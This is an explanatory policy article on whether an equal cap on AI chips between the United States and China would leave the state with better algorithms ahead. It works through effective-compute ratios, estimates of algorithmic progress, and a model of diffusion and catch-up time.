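# Equal AI chip caps and the advantage of the state with better algorithms

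## What is an equal chip cap, and why might the state behind object to it?

An equal chip cap is an agreed limit that allows each state the same amount of AI computing hardware. The idea comes from a wider debate about international agreements to slow or restrain AI, which centres on the United States and China, where most frontier development (work on the most capable systems) takes place. A state with better training methods and more skilled researchers can build stronger AI from the same number of chips, so its rival may see accepting the cap as agreeing to stay behind.

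### What AI chips do and why an agreement would count them

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Developers need many of these chips to train a model, which means running it on huge amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. They also need chips for inference, which means running the finished model for users, and for experiments to find better methods. *Compute* is the computing work available for training and running AI, measured in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). Nvidia's H100, often used as a reference unit, performs up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

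In *2028* (2026), the developer Anthropic calls access to chips the most important ingredient for developing AI. For a treaty to limit chips effectively, inspectors also have to be able to find them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier developers need thousands of them. Sixteen H100 chips, for example, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

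Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories, in Taiwan, the United States and China, can make them. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and inspectors could trace many of the rest through customer records. The forecasting group behind Plan A, a proposal for a US-China agreement, estimates that a search could locate 98.5% of existing chips, though nobody has attempted one. Checking what the chips are doing is harder than finding them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the on-chip meters and cryptographic proofs that many proposals rely on do not yet exist at the standard governments would need.

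### What a cap can count

The simplest cap limits the number of chips each state holds. Since chips differ in speed, negotiators would have to convert them to a common unit. They would also have to decide whether to count chips on a state's territory, chips its companies own, or chips those companies rent abroad. A 2025 American export rule, which imposed national chip caps on other countries, faced both problems. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the rule let each country in a middle tier import processing performance equal to roughly 50,000 H100s in total between 2025 and 2027. Cloud companies that Washington had vetted could install more chips in those countries outside the national limit.

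A cap can instead count total operations over a period, say a year. A state could then own many chips and leave some idle, so inspectors would need records of use as well as a list of chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss limits on FLOP that a special processor attached to each AI chip would verify. They note that a limit on total data-centre compute would need only effective tracking of the chip supply, without such a device.

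Most proposals instead limit the size of a single training run. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a limit does not equalise hardware. A thousand H100s running at half their peak speed would finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 23 days. A state with ten thousand H100s could complete ten such runs in the same time, or serve ten times as many users.

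Aarne and Petrie also consider limits on what AI systems can do, as measured by tests. Such limits would take methods into account, but the tests would have to work even when a developer is determined to hide a model's abilities. A state with more efficient methods could also still run more copies of a permitted model.

### What it means to be ahead

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *Effective compute* is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If two states each hold 100,000 identical chips and one has twice the algorithmic efficiency, it has as much effective compute as the other would have with 200,000.

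The *leader* is the state ahead in methods and talent, and the *follower* is the state behind, regardless of how many chips each holds. A state can lead in methods but trail in chips, so the word "lead" always needs a qualifier.

Methods also spread from leader to follower through papers, released models, staff moves, copying or theft. This is called *diffusion*. One channel is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Diffusion affects *catch-up time*, the number of months a follower needs to reach the level of a leader that has stopped. Catch-up time differs from the calendar lag, which is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. The economist Li Gan gives an example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) in which a follower with a lag of six months needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because less is left to copy as the gap closes.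 The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows why the two measures should be kept separate.

*Breakout time* is the time a state that breaks an agreement needs to reach a decisive capability. The *response window* is the time the other state has to detect the breakout and respond usefully. In Gan's model, if the leader has paused and the follower cheats, the leader's response window equals the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

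### The objection in five premises

The follower's case against an equal chip cap runs as follows.

1. AI capability depends on both chips and methods.
2. An equal chip cap equalises only the chips.
3. Negotiators cannot count or cap methods and talent as easily as chips.
4. The leader in methods therefore stays ahead.
5. A state will not sign away its chance to catch up.

Few people dispute that AI capability depends on both chips and methods. Scher and colleagues say that if an agreement limits only one, capabilities can keep rising through the other. It is still unclear how much better methods matter when both sides have the same chips. If a large lead in efficiency makes a state's models only slightly more capable, the state behind has little reason to object to an equal cap.

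By definition, the cap equalises only chips, but it would also affect algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips for experiments and increasingly use AI systems to help with the research itself. Aarne and Petrie describe a loop in which a state with more compute spends the surplus on algorithmic progress. With equal stocks, neither side would have that surplus. An equal cap would also change the existing balance of hardware, so the premise needs to be tested against the actual holdings of the United States and China to see which side the cap would favour.

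Methods and talent can also be limited, though less easily than chips. The MIRI draft would restrict research directly and verify the restriction through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. It presents this as feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Algorithmic advances are also hard to keep secret. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, notes that researchers can often memorise them, and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak. Even under its strictest option, which confines researchers and auditors to a secure data centre and lets them send nothing out, the figure is about 14%. It rises to about 47% where researchers come and go, and to 67% where nearly all research is public.

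Those guesses weaken the inference that a state will stay ahead because its algorithms are hard to cap. If inspectors cannot confiscate a method from the leader, the leader may also struggle to keep it from the follower. The fourth premise therefore depends on whether the head start would last while the cap holds. It also depends on who could break out first and who would have time to respond, because even a head start of a few months could be enough for the leader to break the agreement and win.

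The last premise is political, and its most direct statement comes from a forum note with little authority. In *alesziegler's quick takes*, alesziegler tentatively argues that neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a subordinate position in AI, and expects either a continuing race or a ceiling on capabilities that is the same for both. There is some evidence that Beijing cares about closing the gap. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, says that at the two governments' 2024 dialogue on AI safety, the American side sent technical experts and the Chinese side sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. It also describes a long-standing Chinese refusal to accept substantive arms control. But the complaints about export controls suggest that China might welcome a cap that let it hold as many chips as the United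 States.

The premise also leaves out what the state would get by refusing. Each state judges an offer against its *no-deal outcome*, which is what it expects to happen without an agreement. In Gan's model, that outcome is a race. A follower that expects to fall further behind in the race might prefer a deal that keeps the gap fixed. One of Plan A's authors, replying to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the party falling behind will generally have more reason to want a deal. According to the critique, China probably doesn't see itself as falling behind, given its strength in batteries, power generation and robots.

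If the state behind would refuse the cap alone, the other side can add *compensation*, which is anything a state receives in return for accepting terms it would otherwise refuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical agreement under which China checks that American development is slowing and perhaps also gets the previous generation of AI models or a share of the economic gains. Judging whether a state will give up its chance to catch up therefore means asking when a state that is behind would accept, what earlier arms agreements did for the weaker side, and what the state behind could be given.

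### The mirror objection

The state ahead in chips might also object, because accepting parity means giving up its lead. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a version of this argument against Plan A. It argues that the plan "evens the scales" between the United States and China, because China would nearly catch up in compute and publishing algorithms would close the gap in methods. If the agreement then collapsed, China would enter the new race in a much stronger position than it holds today. Forethought calls the objection far from decisive, because it thinks Plan A's reduction in the risk of AI takeover outweighs this problem. Astral Codex Ten reports the same point as a reason for China to sign, since an enforced tie favours the side that is behind.

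Some American proposals seek a lead rather than parity. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, want export rules to keep America's total compute ahead. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to resist guaranteeing a balance of power and to offer instead a narrower promise that their AI will not threaten other states' sovereignty. States that are behind may push for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

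How the two objections combine depends on which state has more chips. If the leader in methods also has more chips, parity removes one of its two advantages, and the follower ends up closer but still behind. If the follower has more chips, parity removes the advantage that made up for its weaker methods, and both objections belong to the same state. A cap also only sets a maximum, so a state that cannot make or buy enough chips to reach it will remain below it.

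### Who has proposed what

No published proposal appears to include equal national stocks of chips. Proposals usually set one training limit for everyone. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The strict limit on a training run is 10²⁴ FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10²⁵ in a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in two others, by Miotti and by Aguirre, which also limit processing speed. The other four focus on verification. Even the "global compute cap" in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti helped to draft, is a ban on AI systems above a single threshold. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026) is based on the MIRI thresholds.

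Other schemes treat states unequally. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and acknowledges that critics may think it unfair to allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others. Plan A narrows the gap in hardware without closing it. According to Forethought, the United States would hold 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China 20%.

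The closest proposal to a cap on national chip stocks is Aarne and Petrie's option of limiting total deployed data-centre compute. They present it as a way to uphold the existing balance of power, which states would have to negotiate, but do not say that the limits should be equal. A commenter on the launch post for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the scenario that contains Plan A, suggests heavily restricting the world's supply of compute while algorithms continue to improve. Forethought leans towards something similar, at least at the start. Neither proposal sets national shares, but under either, better algorithms would be the main source of progress, so a lead in them would matter more.

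The follower's objection therefore applies to more than equal chip stocks. If every state faces the same training limit, the leader still gets a better model out of 10²⁴ FLOP than the follower does. Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, which would stop the leader from adding to its advantage. They list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

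## How much do better methods count when both sides have the same chips?

An equal chip cap removes one part of the gap between two states and leaves the other. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency, C for compute and E for effective compute. Then

E = A × C,

and the gap between a leader in methods (state 1) and a follower (state 2) is

E₁/E₂ = (A₁/A₂) × (C₁/C₂).

If both states hold the same chips, C₁/C₂ is 1 and the gap is A₁/A₂. Nobody can observe that ratio directly, but it can be estimated roughly from how far the follower's methods lag and how fast methods improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of r each year and the follower's methods are m months behind, then A₁/A₂ = r^(m/12).

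### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that methods improve threefold a year and that the leader in methods is six months ahead and has ten times the follower's chips. The ratio of the two sides' efficiency, A₁/A₂, is then 3^0.5, or about 1.7. The leader has about 17 times the follower's effective compute without a cap, and about 1.7 times with equal chips. To match the leader's effective compute, the follower would need about 1.7 times the leader's chips, for instance 173,000 against 100,000. If the lead is nine months, the ratio is 3^0.75, or about 2.3, and the cap reduces the leader's advantage in effective compute from about 23 times to 2.3 times.

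The follower can also make up the difference by training for longer. If the leader trains a model on its whole stock of chips for 90 days, the follower can match that effective compute by training on an equal stock for about 156 days. The leader can use its chips for something else during the extra weeks. A limit on the operations in each training run would prevent the follower from catching up this way, because neither side could exceed the limit, however long it trained.

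The ratio of 1.7 can be converted into capability using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a slope from earlier work of about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7. On that slope, the leader in the six-month example is about 18.5 points ahead without a cap and 3.6 points ahead with one, so the cap would remove about four fifths of the lead. The remaining lead would be roughly the gap between two successive models from one company. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026 and its GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Hardware also matters a lot in Gan's model, where giving the follower the leader's compute cuts its catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4.

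Parity helps the leader in methods if it starts with fewer chips. With the same six-month lead but a quarter of the follower's chips, its effective compute is 1.7 × 0.25, or about 0.43 times the follower's. Equal chips would raise that ratio to 1.7, putting the leader in methods ahead overall. The follower therefore has a much stronger reason to object than in the first example.

### How fast methods improve

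The threefold rate in the example comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who in 2024 analysed 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates run from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) compares the main ones and explains why they differ.

Most researchers work from records of released models. Some pick a level of capability and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it fell from model to model. Others fit a statistical model that relates compute, capability and release date. Both approaches have little data to work with, since companies rarely publish how much compute they used. Comparing just two models can give an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace held for a year, the improvement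 would be 5¹², or more than 200 million-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a sixfold improvement a year with its main method, and 10-fold and 20-fold with two alternatives. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. It uses the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach each level of capability, and its 60-fold figure is an average across levels, with weights that the author chose by judgement. Epoch AI reports that the author's overall guess is 20-fold. The guide's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

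Experiments give lower figures. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports training small models with each year's published recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, and finds that efficiency rose 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data constant and gets 1.6-fold from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s as fast as possible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an earlier paper by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), tests individual innovations, extrapolates to 2023 compute budgets, and gets about 2.1-fold a year.

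The table shows what each rate would mean for two states with equal chips, using the formula above.

| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | A₁/A₂ with a 6-month lead | A₁/A₂ with a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small training runs, recipes and data | 1.57× (1.49 to 1.65) | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Innovations of 2012–2023, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 1.4 | 1.7 |
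| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Released models, 2012–2023 | 3× (1.5 to 64) | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Released models, main method | 6× (2 to 50) | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10× (2 to 50) | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| MIRI | Cheapest models to reach each level | 60× | 7.7 | 22 |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a six-month lead in methods is worth about 7.5 points on the capabilities index. That is twice as much as in the worked example, but half of what a tenfold advantage in chips is worth on the same slope. A lead of six to nine months would count for about as much as a tenfold advantage in chips only at MIRI's 60-fold rate, the highest in the table.

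These rates are also an awkward basis for comparing two states, because Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed in their statistical work that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which amounts to setting A₁/A₂ to 1. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. The table therefore gives the edge that a six- or nine-month lag would produce if methods spread evenly over time, but the edge between two actual states could be larger or smaller.

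A lead in "methods" may also come largely from better data. In the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, over six years, better datasets raised efficiency 12-fold and better model recipes raised it 3.7-fold. Developers can buy some kinds of data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. A follower with money could close that part of the gap without matching the leader's researchers.

### Why the size of the cap matters

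So far A has been a fixed number for each state, but Gundlach and colleagues found that it depends heavily on how much compute a developer uses. They trained small language models of various sizes, using both LSTMs (an older type of neural network that reads text one step at a time) and transformers (the type behind nearly all current systems). At the weaker of two performance levels, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At the stronger level, which takes more compute, it was 29 times as efficient, and they estimated that it was about 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute budgets.

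Together, the innovations studied improved efficiency by a factor of about 3,360 between 2012 and 2023 for a developer with a 2023 frontier compute budget. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold. The switch to transformers and a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data account for 88% of the larger gain, measured in logarithms. Most other changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and by about the same factor at every scale.

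If the leader's private methods behave like the transformer, then A₁/A₂ grows with the size of the training runs, so the leader would keep its edge under a high cap but lose some of it under a low one. The effect also depends on how the two sides reach parity. If the cap forces the leader down to the follower's stock, the leader loses chips and some of the efficiency its methods had at larger scale. If the follower instead builds up to the leader's stock, it gets more out of the methods it already has, but any better methods the leader has that work at scale keep their full value.

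An equal chip cap would probably count as high in this sense. If each state had 100,000 H100s running at half their peak speed, it could complete a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* puts today's training runs at about 10²⁶ FLOP. A low cap would be closer to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Forethought argues that such a limit would hold up better than they expect, because much of the historical threefold improvement depended on growing budgets, and that there would be less need to restrict research.

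This result calls for caution because the transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), and the figures for 2023 extrapolate over several orders of magnitude. The data behind *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* are too sparse to check the pattern. More importantly for a treaty, every serious developer already uses transformers, so the largest gain in the data, which came from adopting them, adds nothing to the gap between two states today. Gundlach and colleagues find that the same series of modern models improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. The result matters for a treaty only if the methods that the leader alone has also improve with scale.

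Some methods probably help more as compute grows. Forethought cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, over ordinary models keeps rising with compute. It thinks the same is likely for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the technique behind recent reasoning models, though nobody has measured this cleanly. Other methods help less as compute grows. Careful filtering of training data helps small models most, and one paper that Forethought discusses found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A leader whose strength was data filtering would lose part of its edge under a high cap.

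Good methods are also easier to find with more compute. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, while at small scale a researcher might miss the difference. A high cap therefore makes the leader's methods more valuable but also easier for less skilled researchers to discover.

### What a single figure for A leaves out

The estimates above mostly measure the operations needed to train a finished model, but developers use most of their research compute for other work. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Two states with equal chip stocks would therefore differ in how well their researchers choose experiments and how soon they abandon bad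 ones. That difference does not affect A until it has produced a better method.

A cap would limit such research less than one might expect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. When an idea needs so little hardware, the quality of the researchers matters more. But Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, and the compute requirements are rising. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s.

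Engineering across many chips is another skill that A captures badly. As models and clusters grow, training runs become unstable, memory runs out and data moves too slowly between processors. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's article, better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable at all, and only secondarily because they saved operations. A quarter of the innovations in Barnett's list needed almost no operations to develop, but some of them needed many chips for testing. ZeRO, for example, spreads a model's memory over many processors, and its developers used hardware equal to about 50 H100s. A limit on chips could affect this kind of work even though a limit on total operations would hardly affect it.

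This skill adds to the leader's edge when a treaty counts chips. Suppose the leader runs its chips at 45% of peak speed and the follower manages 30%. The leader then performs 1.5 times as many operations on the same hardware, and the gap in the six-month example grows from 1.7 to 2.6. A treaty that counted operations would remove this extra factor of 1.5. Gundlach found that gains of this kind contributed only about a 1.1-fold improvement to progress in the NanoGPT contest between 2024 and 2026. However, that contest uses eight chips, and the harder problems appear with thousands.

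Efficiency in use also matters, because each state must run its models on its capped stock of chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it estimates that efficiency in use improves about threefold a year. The match with the threefold rate for training is partly a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the two figures measure different things, and attributes most of the gain in use to distillation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a figure of 3.2-fold from the same research, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At 3.2-fold a year, a six-month lead would let a state run about 1.8 times as many copies of an equally capable model.

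In Tadepalli's model, those copies do AI research, so improving efficiency in use has an effect like adding researchers. A leader ahead in both training and use would have a somewhat better model and more copies of it working on the next one. How much this adds is very uncertain. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, the widest spread Tadepalli finds for any input.

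The unit a treaty uses to count chips also matters. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two chip stocks with the same arithmetic speed can therefore support different numbers of agents, so a state could gain under an equal cap on arithmetic speed by choosing chips that are better at running models.

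## Would the head start shrink or last while the cap holds?

An efficiency ratio measures the gap between two states at one moment, but a treaty would run for years. During that time the leader would find new methods, while the follower would do its own research and learn some of the leader's methods. Whether a follower that signs gives up its chance to catch up depends on whose algorithms would improve faster once both sides have the same chips.

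### How a follower gains on a leader that stops

In Gan's model, the follower's capability grows by a + δG each month. Its own research adds a, and diffusion adds δG, a share δ of the capability gap G between it and the leader. The follower therefore learns less from the leader as the gap narrows.

If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG).

Starting from a gap G₀, the solution is

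G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ,

which reaches zero at the catch-up time

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a).

This example uses round numbers close to Gan's. One unit of capability is what the leader gains in a month at full pace, and the follower is six units behind. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace, gaining 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Diffusion then closes 0.8/6, or about 13%, of the gap each month.

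After the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to close the six-unit gap. It would take six months if it held its speed, but by then it has closed only 4.1 units and slowed to 0.45 units a month. It closes the last part of the gap almost entirely through its own research.

Gan's full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and models improve. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress.

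Nobody has measured these parameters. The lag and the catch-up time are judgements from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan used them to calculate the share of progress that diffusion must supply. That share is sensitive to the inputs. In the constant-speed version, with the same 12-month catch-up, it falls from 94% for a four-month lead to 58% for an eight-month lead.

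### When the leader keeps advancing

An equal chip cap doesn't stop the leader. If the leader advances at pace v, the gap changes at the rate

dG/dt = v − a − δG.

It stops changing when diffusion exactly offsets the leader's faster research, so it settles at

G* = (v − a)/δ.

Over time, the gap moves towards this width, whether it starts wider or narrower. A leader whose own research is faster than the follower's therefore keeps a lead, but the lead can't grow beyond that width if the speeds stay constant. If both sides' own research is equally fast, the gap shrinks towards zero. If the follower's is faster, the follower eventually overtakes the leader.

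Equalizing chips removes only the part of v − a that comes from the difference in chips. We can estimate that part using Gan's assumption that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it, so four times the compute doubles the pace. In the example, the leader's own research is five times as fast as the follower's, at 1 unit a month against 0.2. If the leader has ten times the follower's chips, the chips account for a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and talent accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.6.

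If the follower now builds up to the leader's stock, its own research rises from 0.2 to 0.63 units a month. The gap settles at (1 − 0.63)/0.133, or about 2.8 units. The cap therefore removes a little more than half of the lead, and the rest remains because of talent. The table shows this case and some variations.

| Case | Leader's pace v | Follower's own research a | Share of gap closed monthly δ | Settled gap (units) | Settled lag (months) |
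|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, leader has ten times the chips | 1 | 0.2 | 13% | 6 | 6 |
| Equal chips, follower builds up | 1 | 0.63 | 13% | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Equal chips, leader cuts down | 0.32 | 0.2 | 13% | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Equal chips, follower builds up, diffusion halved | 1 | 0.63 | 6.7% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Equal chips and equal talent | 1 | 1 | 13% | 0 | 0 |

Whether the head start lasts depends heavily on how much of the leader's speed comes from talent. If the leader had 25 times the follower's chips, the chips would explain the whole fivefold difference, and an equal cap would eventually close the gap. Gan's fitted values suggest a larger role for talent. At the same date and level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace, which is what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips should reach 32%, so something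 besides chips would have to be holding it back. Gan does not estimate how much of the difference comes from chips and how much from talent.

Gan's figure of 4.4 months for a follower with the leader's compute does not settle the question either. In that case diffusion is zero and the follower's research capacity equals the leader's, which rules out a talent gap by assumption.

### Whether methods keep improving under a cap

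The settled gap matters only if both sides keep making progress with limited hardware. The best evidence that they would is Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. To estimate the compute used to develop each one, Barnett added up the operations behind every model that the researchers trained for the original paper, including comparison runs, and noted the speed of their hardware. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's older P100 chips.

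A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. A cap on total operations, set at the amount OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, would also have ruled out about half.

An equal cap between two large states would be far looser. Even the 1,000 H100s that Barnett projects for a typical innovation in 2028 would be 1% of a national stock of 100,000. Researchers can also adapt to scarcity by running their hardware for longer, stopping weak experiments sooner and choosing ideas that need less compute. The Chinese developer Z.ai may be a recent example. It released GLM-5.4 in November 2026 while a larger model was running late. The company says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models three to four times its size, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

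Methods would therefore keep improving on both sides, and the same chips would support stronger AI every year. *The Closing Window* treats this as a threat to any limit on compute. Governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and the limits would stop working if a single consumer chip could one day train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Progress would probably slow, though, because much of the past efficiency gain seems to have depended on growing compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and a fixed cap would end that growth. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case where a better algorithm helps only while a developer has enough compute to exploit it. In that case, capability eventually stops rising under a fixed cap, and researchers turn to getting more out of small training runs, as academic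 laboratories partly do today.

In that extreme case the cap would end the lead by itself. Two states with equal chips would face the same ceiling, and a leader that reached it could advance no further while the other state caught up. Barnett's findings make a hard ceiling look unlikely, since many useful ideas needed little compute. But the findings cover only published successes in pre-training, so they don't show how much a leader could improve through such ideas once its compute budget stopped growing.

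### Why a smaller gap can mean a longer lag

A slower leader takes more months to make the same gain in capability. A leader gaining one unit a month needs six months to gain six units, while one gaining 0.32 units a month needs about 19.

Suppose the leader in the example reaches parity by giving up nine tenths of its chips, so that its pace drops to 0.32 while the gap is still six units. Over the next eight months the gap falls to about 2.6 units. But the leader advances only 2.5 units in that time, so the follower is now roughly where the leader was eight months ago. The follower's calendar lag has grown from six months to eight, even though it is much closer in capability. The lag then shrinks to about 3.4 months after two years, and eventually to 2.8 months.

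If the follower's government measured its lag in months, it could conclude in the first year that the treaty was working against it, even as benchmark scores showed the capability gap narrowing. The capability gap indicates what the leader can do that the follower cannot, while the lag in months is more relevant to who could break out first and how long the other side would have to respond.

In the long run the lag equals (1 − a/v)/δ. Slower diffusion lengthens the lag, but slowing both sides' own research by the same proportion doesn't change it, so the table's two ways of reaching equal chips end with the same lag.

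### How fast methods leak

Halving diffusion doubles the lead that talent can support. With equal chips, the lead in the example grows from 2.8 months to 5.5, nearly what it was without a cap. Diffusion matters less when the leader pauses. In Gan's full model, halving it lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. A leader under an equal cap therefore has more to gain from secrecy than one that plans to pause.

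The speed of diffusion is very uncertain. At Gan's rate of 10.6% a month, diffusion alone would halve a gap in about six and a half months. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study of two competing economies, uses a half-life of about five years to illustrate the same process. If diffusion were that slow, a follower with a steady six-month lag would already be doing its own research at about 93% of the leader's pace. If it managed that with fewer chips, it would overtake the leader once it had as many. A short lag can therefore come from heavy copying or from strong research, and an equal cap helps the follower much more if the cause is strong research.

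Methods spread most easily through publication. Google published the transformer in 2017, and Lawfare recounts that OpenAI used it to overtake Google while still a small laboratory. In Gan's model, diffusion stops once the gap reaches zero, so OpenAI could not have overtaken Google by copying alone and also had to do faster research of its own.

Models with open weights, which anyone can download, spread methods too, especially when their developers explain how they trained them. Barnett could trace the techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because both developers explained their training. Some of this knowledge flows from follower to leader. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for its model, though Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. This flow would help the leader stay ahead, but Gan's equation leaves it out.

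Staff who change employers take their knowledge with them, and a state can also steal companies' secrets. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments.

Distillation has attracted the most attention in 2026. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found increasingly sophisticated use of output from American models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its model Claude to the Chinese developer Moonshot.

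Unlike reading a paper, distillation gives the follower a model's answers without showing how the leader built the model. It can close part of the gap without making the follower's own research much better, and it works only while the follower has access to the leader's newest models. It also helps less when the leader slows down. The AI Futures Project uses this to argue for American restraint, since weaker American models would give Chinese companies less to distil.

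American companies and the American government both acted to slow the follower in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil, which lowers δ. The Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, which lowers a. Under its rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to ship American chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese firms more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026).

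The early evidence comes from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. In The Business Times' version of the story, one of them partly blames better safeguards against distillation for the delay to Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and thinks the chip rule could push its release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

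Both companies are looking for ways round the curbs. Constantin reports that Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta and is seeking capacity in Europe, while Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) says China could lag by up to nine months. In the example without a cap, diffusion would have to fall by a third to raise the settled lag from six months to nine.

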